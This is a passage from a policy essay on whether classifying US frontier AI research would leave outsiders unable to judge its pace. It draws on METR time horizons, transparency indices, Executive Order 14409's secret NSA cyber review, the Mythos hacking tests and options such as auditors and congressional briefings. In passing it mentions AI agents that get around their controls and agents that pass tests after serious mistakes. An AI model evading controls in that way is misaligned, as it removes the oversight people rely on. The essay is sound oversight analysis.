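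If secrecy cuts the speed of research by a share s for T months, the project loses sT months of progress. At Aschenbrenner's figure of 10 percent, the project would lose 2.4 months over two years. At 30 percent, it would lose 7.2 months, slightly more than the average Chinese lag that Epoch measured. Secrecy is worthwhile only if it delays rivals by more than the project loses. Nobody has measured s for AI research, and this calculation leaves out whatever the project loses by no longer hearing from outside scientists.

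### Whether a delay of months is enough

Defenders of classification can accept nearly all of this history. If AGI is close, they need a secret to last only until the United States has built AGI and made sure that it is under control, not for decades, and a delay of several months could help a great deal. Holloway estimates that better security in the 1940s would have delayed the first Soviet bomb from 1949 to 1950 or 1951. The Korean War began in June 1950, and Stalin might have been less willing to approve it without a bomb of his own.

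The case is stronger if AI is about to speed up AI research. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects this to produce much faster gains within a year or two (Christiano and Wiblin 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). If he's right, a six-month lead could soon cover as much progress as several years do now.

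Faster research doesn't help officials read test results, argue about them and decide any faster, though, so they can do no more in six months than they could before. Christiano himself draws a different conclusion from his forecast and thinks developers should probably slow down now.

A short delay is also more useful for some secrets than for others. If the weights of a dangerous model are kept from criminals for six months, companies have time to repair the software flaws it can find, whether or not China eventually trains a similar model. Keeping a training method from China for six months helps only if the project uses the time well. Aschenbrenner would spend part of the lead on safety, but the project's leaders might not. During its four years as the only nuclear power, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy but failed to agree on terms with the Soviet Union,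 and its stockpile grew from nine bombs in 1946 to about 170 in 1949.

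## What outsiders would lose in judging AI progress

Classifying AI research to keep it from foreign spies would also keep it from scientists, journalists, investors, legislators and voters at home. These outsiders already see only part of what happens inside the leading companies, but they can measure how capable the public models are and roughly how fast those models are improving. How much of this ability they would lose depends on whether a government classified only training methods, the details of training runs too, or the newest models themselves.

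### How outsiders measure progress now

The simplest measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. Anyone who can buy access to a model can give it the test and count the right answers. But a benchmark is useful only while it is hard for models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey, found that models now master within months some tests meant to last for years. On Humanity's Last Exam, which its makers designed to be hard for AI, the best models' scores rose 30 percentage points in a year.

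Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. It gives each model a capability score C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, choosing the values that best fit all the known results. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), which is 50% when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. An old model and a new one can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, provided other models were tested on both sets. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, which includes models it hasn't released.

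METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the time horizons of AI models. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, give the same tasks to AI models, and fit a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the model's success rate is 50 percent. A 16-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

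The method works only if some of the tasks are too hard for the model. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November and used public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, reports that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

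METR also asked the models to design new AI evaluations, a task that requires judgement. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Outsiders can therefore also learn from open testing what AI still does badly. Without it, they would find it harder to dismiss exaggerated claims about a secret project.

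Outsiders also try to explain why models improve. They can estimate the computing used in a training run from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. To estimate algorithmic progress, researchers compare models of similar ability from different years and work out how much less computing the later one needed.

Suppose a new model performs as well as last year's model would have if it had been trained with ten times the computing. If the developer used five times as much computing as last year, better methods account for a factor of two, and if it used twice as much, they account for a factor of five. Anyone can measure the tenfold gain by testing the model, but nobody can tell how much of it came from better methods without an estimate of the computing used.

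Developers also publish system cards, which describe a new model's test results and risks, and some report how much of their own research AI does. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Outsiders can't repeat these measurements, because the tasks are OpenAI's internal work.

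Outsiders learn which methods work from published papers, and they can learn something about the resources behind a model from data on chips, electricity and spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power of five leading developers from financial filings, analysts' estimates, company disclosures about power capacity, and Epoch AI's own study of large data centres. Epoch AI has also taken research computing costs for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from the documents they published when they went public in Hong Kong.

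### What developers already withhold

AI companies used to publish much more. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) notes that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail in 2020. When it released GPT-4 three years later, it withheld the model's size, training data and training compute.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic record of what AI companies disclose. It scores each company on 100 kinds of information, from where it got its data to how it handles misuse. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), 13 companies averaged about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36, and xAI tied for last at 14.

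The fall from 58 to 40 probably exaggerates the decline in transparency. The researchers rewrote the questions and raised the standard for several of them. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) also mentions this reason for caution. The 2024 score was unusually high partly because companies disclosed new information in reports they wrote for the index. But the companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 74 percent of those the researchers contacted agreed to write such a report, and in 2025 only 30 percent did, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some companies also clearly reversed earlier disclosures. AI21 Labs, for example, published the amount of computing it used for training in 2024 and then stopped.

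Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training and how people use their products, all of which would help explain progress. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and design. Most companies published test results, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score comes from having seen the answers.

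Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about how the developer made it. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release weights, yet they scored only 32 and 26. Legal duties haven't always produced openness either. The European Union requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not.

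Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of several of their most resource-intensive systems. The companies also don't appear to have published how much computing they used to train their 2026 flagship models. Outsiders can still estimate this from other clues, but they lack most of the numbers needed for either of the usual calculations.

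The companies also have models that the public can't use, some of which became known in 2026. Besides the leak that exposed Mythos, the main source was METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they learned of three unreleased models, which finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Another model, from 2022, had never been released.

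METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer, unreleased models. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

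The unreleased models strengthen the case that Anthropic has sped up, but they don't show by how much, or whether the whole industry has too. METR's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 are hardly different. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when every developer's models are included.

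Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

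Frontier AI research is already quite secretive. The main change under classification would be that a company could no longer decide for itself to share its work with outsiders. Anthropic chose to give METR access and let it publish a conclusion. If the research had been classified, METR's staff would have needed clearances, and the government could have stopped them from publishing anything.

### Which measures would survive

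The table compares three degrees of secrecy. In the first, the government classifies training methods, but companies may still sell their models and discuss how much computing power they use. In the second, it also classifies the size, timing and cost of training runs. In the third, the newest models stay inside the project, and their test results are secret too.

| Evidence | Methods secret | Training runs secret too | Newest models hidden |
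|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and Epoch's index | Survive | Survive | Cover only older or foreign models |
| METR's time horizons | Survive | Survive | Cover only older or foreign models |
| Training-computing estimates | Survive, with less technical detail | Rough guesses from chips and power | Little beyond a project's total capacity |
| Algorithmic-progress estimates | Survive in total, without the reasons | Mostly lost for US models | Lost for the hidden models |
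| System cards | Survive without details of training | Test results survive | Lost, unless officials release a version |
| AI's share of research | Partly survives | Partly survives | Probably lost |
| Papers on frontier training | Only foreign and older ones | Only foreign and older ones | Only foreign and older ones |
| Chips, power and spending | Survive | Totals survive, but not what they are for | Totals survive, but not what they are for |

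If the government classified only methods, outsiders would keep the most useful measures of progress, because they can test a model without knowing how it was trained. They would lose much of the explanation for that progress, which matters for forecasts. Progress that comes mainly from larger training runs may slow when money or electricity runs short, while progress from better methods may not. Classifying training runs too would make it even harder to tell which is responsible.

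Figures on AI's share of research are a borderline case for classification. The percentage of tasks that agents complete doesn't reveal a training method, but officials might decide that a breakdown by type of work does, since it would show rivals where AI helps most. Fist and colleagues would keep some cutting-edge breakthroughs secret, but they think companies could publish industry-wide trends with little harm, because most leading developers in the United States and China probably know them already.

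Hiding the models would do far more damage, because outsiders could run the capability tests in the table only on foreign models and those the project chose to release. They could use Chinese open-weight models to estimate the project's minimum capabilities, since an American project with more chips could presumably do at least as well, but they couldn't tell how much better it was doing.

### A year without measurements

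Suppose the government hides the newest models when the best one has a 16-hour horizon, and public measurement stops there. Outsiders could then estimate the hidden horizon only by extending the old trend. Their estimate would be H₀ × 2^(t/d), where H₀ is the last public horizon, t is the number of days since measurement stopped and d is the doubling time in days. In January 2026, METR gave doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

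| Doubling time | After six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 31 hours | 58 hours | about 210 hours |
| 131 days | 42 hours | 110 hours | about 760 hours |
| 89 days | 66 hours | 275 hours | about 4,700 hours |

After a year, the best model might handle tasks that take a person anywhere from a week and a half to nearly seven weeks. After two years, the range would be from about five weeks to more than two years of full-time work. All three doubling times come from METR's data and differ only in the period they cover, so an outsider would have no new evidence for choosing between them.

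These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because they assume that the doubling time stays constant, which it might not. Horizons of hundreds of hours would be hard to measure even with full access, since somebody has to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each task. A model that does well on tasks with checkable answers may also still have poor judgement.

Even with a single official figure, outsiders couldn't tell whether progress had sped up. If the government announced after a year that the horizon was 110 hours, it might have doubled steadily every 131 days. It might also have reached about 110 hours by doubling every 196 days in the first half of the year and every 98 days in the second. If the latest pace then continued, the horizon a year later would be about 760 hours in the first case and nearly 1,500 in the second. Outsiders would need at least one measurement from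 the middle of the year to tell the two cases apart.

A milder version of this happened in 2026, when for about six months METR's public tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The horizon reported in November, a working week of about 40 hours, is close to the table's middle figure for six months. That agreement is weak evidence for a 131-day doubling time, because the 16 hours was only a lower limit for the best model in May and METR changed its tasks. METR could resume the series only because its researchers could still use the models.

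### What happens if outsiders see everything late

A project might release each model after a fixed delay instead of stopping publication. If the lag is always L months and the horizon doubles every d months, the public figure is too low by a factor of 2^(L/d). With a six-month lag and a four-month doubling time, the true horizon is about 2.8 times the public one. The public trend would still have the same doubling time as the real one, so outsiders would know how fast AI was improving but not how good it currently was.

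Many people could tolerate a six-month lag, and a forecaster who knew about it could add six months of progress to her estimates. But she would learn of any change in pace six months late, and would then need to see several more models to be sure of it. A constant lag also hides more progress when the pace increases. If the doubling time fell to two months, a six-month lag would hide three doublings, or a factor of eight.

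The lag probably wouldn't stay constant either. If it grows, progress looks slower than it is. Suppose it rises steadily from three months to nine over a year. The public then sees only six months' worth of progress in those 12 months, so a horizon that really doubles every four months appears to double every eight. If the lag shrinks from nine months to three over a year, the public sees 18 months' worth of progress in 12, and a developer that has only started releasing its models sooner appears to have sped up. If releases stop, the lag grows by a month every month, and progress appears to stop.

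Nobody outside the companies knows well how long the lag between finishing a model and releasing it is now. Daniel Kokotajlo guessed three to nine months. The first of the three Anthropic models that METR described finished training in July and was still unreleased on 5 November, more than three months later. That fits the lower part of his range, but it is only one model at one company. METR also published roughly how fast those models were improving before the public could use them, so outsiders may learn a model's scores before they can test it.

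### Whether products, spending and power would reveal the pace

A defender of classification could reply that nobody can hide progress on this scale. Companies have to sell products to pay for their data centres, the data centres are enormous, and a model that could do months of work alone would soon affect the economy.

If only methods and training runs were secret, outsiders could still largely judge progress, because customers would test each new model on the day it came out, as they do now. Judging progress would be harder if the newest models stayed hidden. A state-funded project wouldn't need to sell its best model, and a company working for it could offer customers a smaller or older one. Outsiders testing that model would learn only the minimum that the project could do.

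Electricity use is a poor guide to computing power and a worse one to capability. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its total power capacity over time. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to the equivalent of 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100 chips. Electrical capacity rose about 9.5-fold in two years while computing power rose about 17-fold, because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity. Estimates are much rougher for companies that disclose less. Google DeepMind's computing power at the end of 2025 could have been equivalent to between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s.

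Even a precise total wouldn't show what the chips were doing. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving customers. Epoch AI thinks most of the computing OpenAI used for research in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not final training runs. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI's power figures may or may not include the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI models in its own products. National totals are even less informative, since Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

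METR's findings at Anthropic are the best evidence against relying on power and spending to judge AI progress. Its researchers were confident that the company's speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. They guessed, though they were very uncertain, that about 80 percent of it came from using AI in research. If they're right, someone watching only Anthropic's data centres would have seen nothing unusual while its rate of progress roughly doubled. The public cannot check much of this because of the redactions.

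Spending is easier to follow while developers raise money from the public. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and will have to publish regular accounts. But securities rules don't let companies put classified information in their filings, and defence contractors generally report secret work as a lump sum. Investors might see that a company's government revenue had tripled but not know what the government had bought.

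Physical evidence can still rule out some claims, because a project can't complete a training run that needs more chips than it has. Outsiders could also infer from a sudden increase in construction that somebody expected large returns. They might detect a powerful hidden model if the government used it, for instance through a series of unexplained scientific results or cyberattacks. But they would struggle to tell whether a new model, thousands of copies of an old one, or a large team of people was responsible.

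### Who would be left to make claims about progress

If the newest models were secret, most claims about them would come from people with something to gain or lose. Officials running a secret project would want Congress to keep paying for it, so they might exaggerate their successes or the rival's. They might also play down dangerous abilities to avoid alarming the public. The US government now tells the public less than it used to even about unclassified models, because its AI testing centre has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

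Companies have mixed motives too, because rapid progress attracts regulators as well as investors and customers. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In a private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes. METR read both versions and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

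This doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. The private version also described the central estimate as more likely too high than too low. But the wording mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold to give early warning of dangerous acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the judgment about the threshold was.

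Employees and leakers would become more important sources, and they can be wrong even when they're honest. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. Staff answered with little thought, and finishing some tasks 12 times as fast doesn't make a whole company move 12 times as fast. METR's own estimate was about two, so a journalist who heard only the leaked staff figure would have got a very different impression.

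METR has fewer financial interests than most. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. But it depends on those companies for access. A group that annoyed a secret project might not be given access again, and the public couldn't replace it with another group that had seen the same evidence.

Sceptics would lose the most. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI does much worse at real research than benchmark-based forecasts imply. He relies on data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's work, which he says shows slower progress than METR's trend would predict. He makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company hasn't published enough detail. Others can check his argument against the same data. If the research were secret, he could still doubt the official account,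 but he would have no data to support his doubts.

Forecasters could still check some official claims. When the project released a model, they could test it and compare the results with what officials had said about it months earlier. If officials had named the test, the score and the date, forecasters could check whether they had been honest and measure how far the public lagged behind the project. A claim such as "a major advance" would be much harder to check. Forecasters could also ask whether the project had enough chips to do what officials claimed, and whether officials told Congress the same thing that contractors told their shareholders.

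Most of these checks work only after a model becomes public, and some models might never become public. That would make it hard for forecasters to improve, because they learn partly by making precise predictions and finding out how far off they were, as American analysts did within weeks of the first Soviet bomb test. A forecaster who predicted a 100-hour horizon for a hidden model might wait years to learn whether the prediction was right.

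## Whether cleared reviewers and official summaries could replace open evidence

A government that hid its best AI models from the public could still let a few people examine them and report what they found. Americans already accept something like this for nuclear warheads, which only cleared scientists inspect. In 2026 the US government began testing unreleased AI models against secret standards, which provides some evidence of how much officials tell the public about such tests. But the research stayed unclassified and companies kept selling their models, so officials had less to hide than they would in a classified programme.

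### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. The order concerns "covered frontier models", whose "advanced cyber capabilities" pass a threshold. Several agencies had 60 days to set that threshold through a classified benchmarking process. The NSA director decides which models cross it after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

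The rest of the scheme is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts as covered. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The public release may come some time after this limited one. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days for government access, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

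The order rules out any licensing requirement, but a developer can't opt out of the NSA's judgement. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that the agency decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). If a developer refused to hand over a model early, the NSA would presumably have to wait for its release to assess it.

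The benchmark covers only hacking. Even if the NSA published every score, outsiders would learn little about whether models were getting better at scientific research or harder to control. The order also doesn't require anyone to report results to Congress or the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that previous testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency either.

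### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline", but the White House wouldn't say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with invited companies. The officials had no plans to publish it, according to sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

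Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from leaks. It applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that it isn't clear how far these limits apply to the developer's own staff.

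The framework leaves out open models, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials, but this matters less for public knowledge because anyone can download and test them. A more serious problem is that officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. If a company uses a model internally for months before preparing it for sale, as Anthropic did in 2026, government reviewers may see it almost as late as everyone else.

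In September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal site Lawfare, which models it covered and whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. No official version appears to have come out since.

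### Reasons for keeping it secret

The White House has given little public explanation of its plans and declined to comment when Axios asked about them. A spokeswoman, Liz Huston, defended the order in general terms as a way to "balance innovation and security". But there are good reasons to keep parts of such a process secret.

If developers knew the questions in a test, they could train their models to answer them, and the scores would mean little. A hacking test might also contain real software flaws that nobody has fixed. Foreign spies would like to know which model did best, because it would be most worth stealing. A company may also show officials more of its work if it trusts them to keep it secret.

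These are reasons to withhold test questions, some results and companies' trade secrets from the public, but not to withhold how long a review may last or what happens when the time runs out.

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre stopped publishing reports on models after the administration told it to in June, according to Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. By November the centre had no permanent director, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House, two former officials told the Associated Press. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

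The centre still publishes advice. In the autumn it joined the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in issuing ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that get around their controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Developers can use the advice, but outsiders can't learn from it how any particular model behaved.

### Publishing the threshold but not the test

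In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, an article for Tech Policy Press, the consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government should keep some technical details secret. She proposes making the threshold public but keeping the test secret, an idea she takes from export controls. The government published the encryption key lengths that required a licence, so companies knew whether they needed one, while officials kept their own assessment methods classified.

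For AI, De Mooy proposes publishing the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and how the NSA's director reaches a decision. If the review period ran out, the company could release the model unless officials named a law that allowed them to stop it. The company would get written reasons and could appeal to another authority. The public would get yearly statistics on reviews and their outcomes, and prompt notice of any restriction.

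Encryption is only partly comparable, because a key's length appears in a product's specifications, while finding out whether a model can break into a network requires a test. A developer near the threshold couldn't predict the result of a secret test. De Mooy suggests also publishing a simple screen, such as the amount of computing used in training. She recognizes that better methods would weaken such a screen over time, and that extra training that uses little computing can give a model new abilities without putting it over the limit.

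Public thresholds could help forecasters as well as companies. Suppose officials set thresholds at tasks that take a skilled person 16, 64 and 256 hours, and announced the month when an American model first passed each one. Each step is a fourfold increase, or two doublings. If models passed the thresholds in January, September and the following March, the doubling time for task length would have fallen from four months to three. Outsiders would learn that progress had sped up without seeing a test question or a model.

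Readers of official summaries would have to trust that officials used the same standard each time and promptly reported when a model crossed a capability threshold. If officials delayed an announcement until after an election, progress would seem to have slowed. The summaries would also be useless for measuring the most advanced work if companies submitted only models that were nearly ready for release.

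Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, focuses more on who runs the test. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. Liu would bring in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as outside assessors. They already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they don't depend on money from AI companies. She would also have the government's standards institute publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

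The research centres work under contract to the Pentagon, which also oversees the NSA, so they would be a better check on the companies' influence and on technical errors than on political pressure from the government. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the review has become effectively compulsory. He thinks the June export order against Anthropic put pressure on OpenAI to accept limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later. OpenAI reportedly got approval for a broad launch on 8 July. Conner points out that, under secret rules, a president could give early access to his own party's campaign organization and deny it to the other party's. He doesn't claim that this has happened, but the public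 couldn't rule it out. He wants Congress to require disclosure and let courts review restrictions.

### What Senator Warner said about Mythos

The public heard about one secret test second-hand, from Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026, he said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks. He said General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, had told him this, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems* (2026).

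*The Economist* quoted the remark three days later. Within about a week, social media users had turned it into a false claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI* explains that the government had been testing its own defences. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, said it would be a mistake to take the quotation literally. He thought the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions", and regretted not adding caveats. But Joshi doesn't appear to have seen the test results, so his explanation was an informed guess.

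An anonymous US official then partly confirmed Warner's account to the Associated Press. The official said Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together, and that Mythos had found some weaknesses in highly secure systems within hours. However, this didn't mean it could have exploited them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

Warner's words could mean that Mythos broke into the systems by itself, that skilled people broke in with its help, or that it found flaws that people might later have been able to exploit. These would be very different levels of ability, and the public evidence supports only the last, which is far short of breaking in. Nobody has said publicly how many systems "almost all" refers to, or how long the same team would have needed without Mythos.

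Warner had heard from the head of the agency, so there is little reason to think he invented the claim. But he was also arguing at the time for compulsory testing before release, and an alarming example helped his case. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and leaders, many of whom regularly used other models for security work, wrote to the government that Mythos was "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They could compare models on ordinary software but had no way to check what had happened on classified networks.

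A short official summary could have settled much of this without describing any technique. Officials could have stated how many systems they tested, how many the testers broke into and how much people had helped. They might reasonably have waited until they had repaired the flaws, since even a success rate could encourage an attacker.

### Outside scientists and company auditors

Each substitute for open evidence gives the public something different to check.

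| Substitute | What the public can check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared outside scientists | Their qualifications, and the reasoning in any public summary | That they saw everything relevant and that officials didn't remove their doubts |
| Auditors or evaluators inside companies | Who they are, and any findings the company lets them publish | The data, and that the company gave them proper access |
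| Briefings to Congress | Members' public statements and votes | What officials told members, and what they left out |
| Delayed declassification | Old official claims, against the released records | Everything until the release date, and whatever stays secret |
| Published totals | Whether the figures are consistent and how they change | The counting, and the quality of the tests |
| Protected whistleblowing | Usually nothing, unless a complaint becomes public | That employees notice problems and that somebody acts on their reports |

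Cleared scientists have sometimes reported findings to the public that their sponsors might not have welcomed. In 2006 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, reviewed whether the plutonium cores of American nuclear weapons were wearing out. It concluded that most types would last more than 100 years, and the government released an unclassified summary. The finding weakened the case for a large new factory that the Energy Department wanted for making replacement cores. Readers couldn't repeat the analysis, but they could see that its conclusion went against the sponsor's interests.

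A group can lose its access because of that independence. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency stopped sponsoring JASON after the group refused to admit members the agency had proposed. A panel on classified AI would need guaranteed access and the right to publish an unclassified dissent. Without these protections, officials could choose more agreeable scientists.

The White House accord of 29 September relies instead on auditors hired by the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, set up internal teams to check the controls, and hire independent external auditors. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments that also include third-party evaluations.

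Some evaluators work inside a company for weeks, as METR's staff did at Anthropic, and can see unreleased models and internal data. An auditor, by contrast, might only check that a company followed its own procedures. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the administration and the companies agreed on 3 December that each company would hire its auditor by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards, and a board committee should have met to review compliance. The milestones don't include publishing the auditors' findings.

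A favourable audit may be weak evidence of safety for now, because there is no standard process for testing how safely AI agents behave in the real world. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that earlier tests would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent could pass such a test after making a huge mistake on the way. Auditors would therefore need to report what they examined as well as whether the model passed.

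### Congress and whistleblowers

Members of Congress don't need security clearances to receive classified information, and they control funding for any national project. They can question officials the public never meets. But they usually can't repeat what they learn, even when an official misleads the public in front of them.

In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper replied, adding, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew from Intelligence Committee briefings that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but he couldn't say so. The public found out three months later, when Edward Snowden leaked a court order. The briefings had kept Wyden well informed, but voters who relied on the public hearing were worse informed than if Clapper had refused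 to answer.

Employees might expose a false official account, but if the work is classified, the law generally protects them only when they report to authorized people, such as an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. It doesn't protect an engineer who gives classified test results to a newspaper, even if the results show that officials lied.

Officials can also delay complaints made through official channels. In 2019 an intelligence employee complained about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general judged the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress. Congress received the complaint and the public saw most of it only after the dispute had become a political crisis. De Mooy would use inspectors general differently. The reviewing authority would have to notify an inspector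 general or Congress when it failed to publish its regular reports, which would expose missing reports more reliably than false ones.

### Statistics and late release

The intelligence agencies already publish totals about some secret programmes. Since 2014 the director of national intelligence has reported roughly how many foreigners the government targets each year under one of its main surveillance laws. The figure rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 246,000 in 2022. The public can see from these reports that the number of targets nearly tripled, but not whether officials chose them properly.

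Totals of AI reviews would have the same limits. If the government reviewed eight models in a year and approved all of them, the models might have been safe, or the threshold for rejecting a model might have been too high. Readers would also learn little about the pace of progress from a yearly total unless it came with scores or dates.

Written summaries can explain more, but officials can leave out their doubts. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies published a paper on Iraq's weapons, based on a longer classified estimate. The public version dropped many of the phrases that marked judgements as uncertain, and didn't reveal that the State Department's analysts disagreed about Iraq's nuclear programme. The government released the estimate's main judgements, including that disagreement, in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

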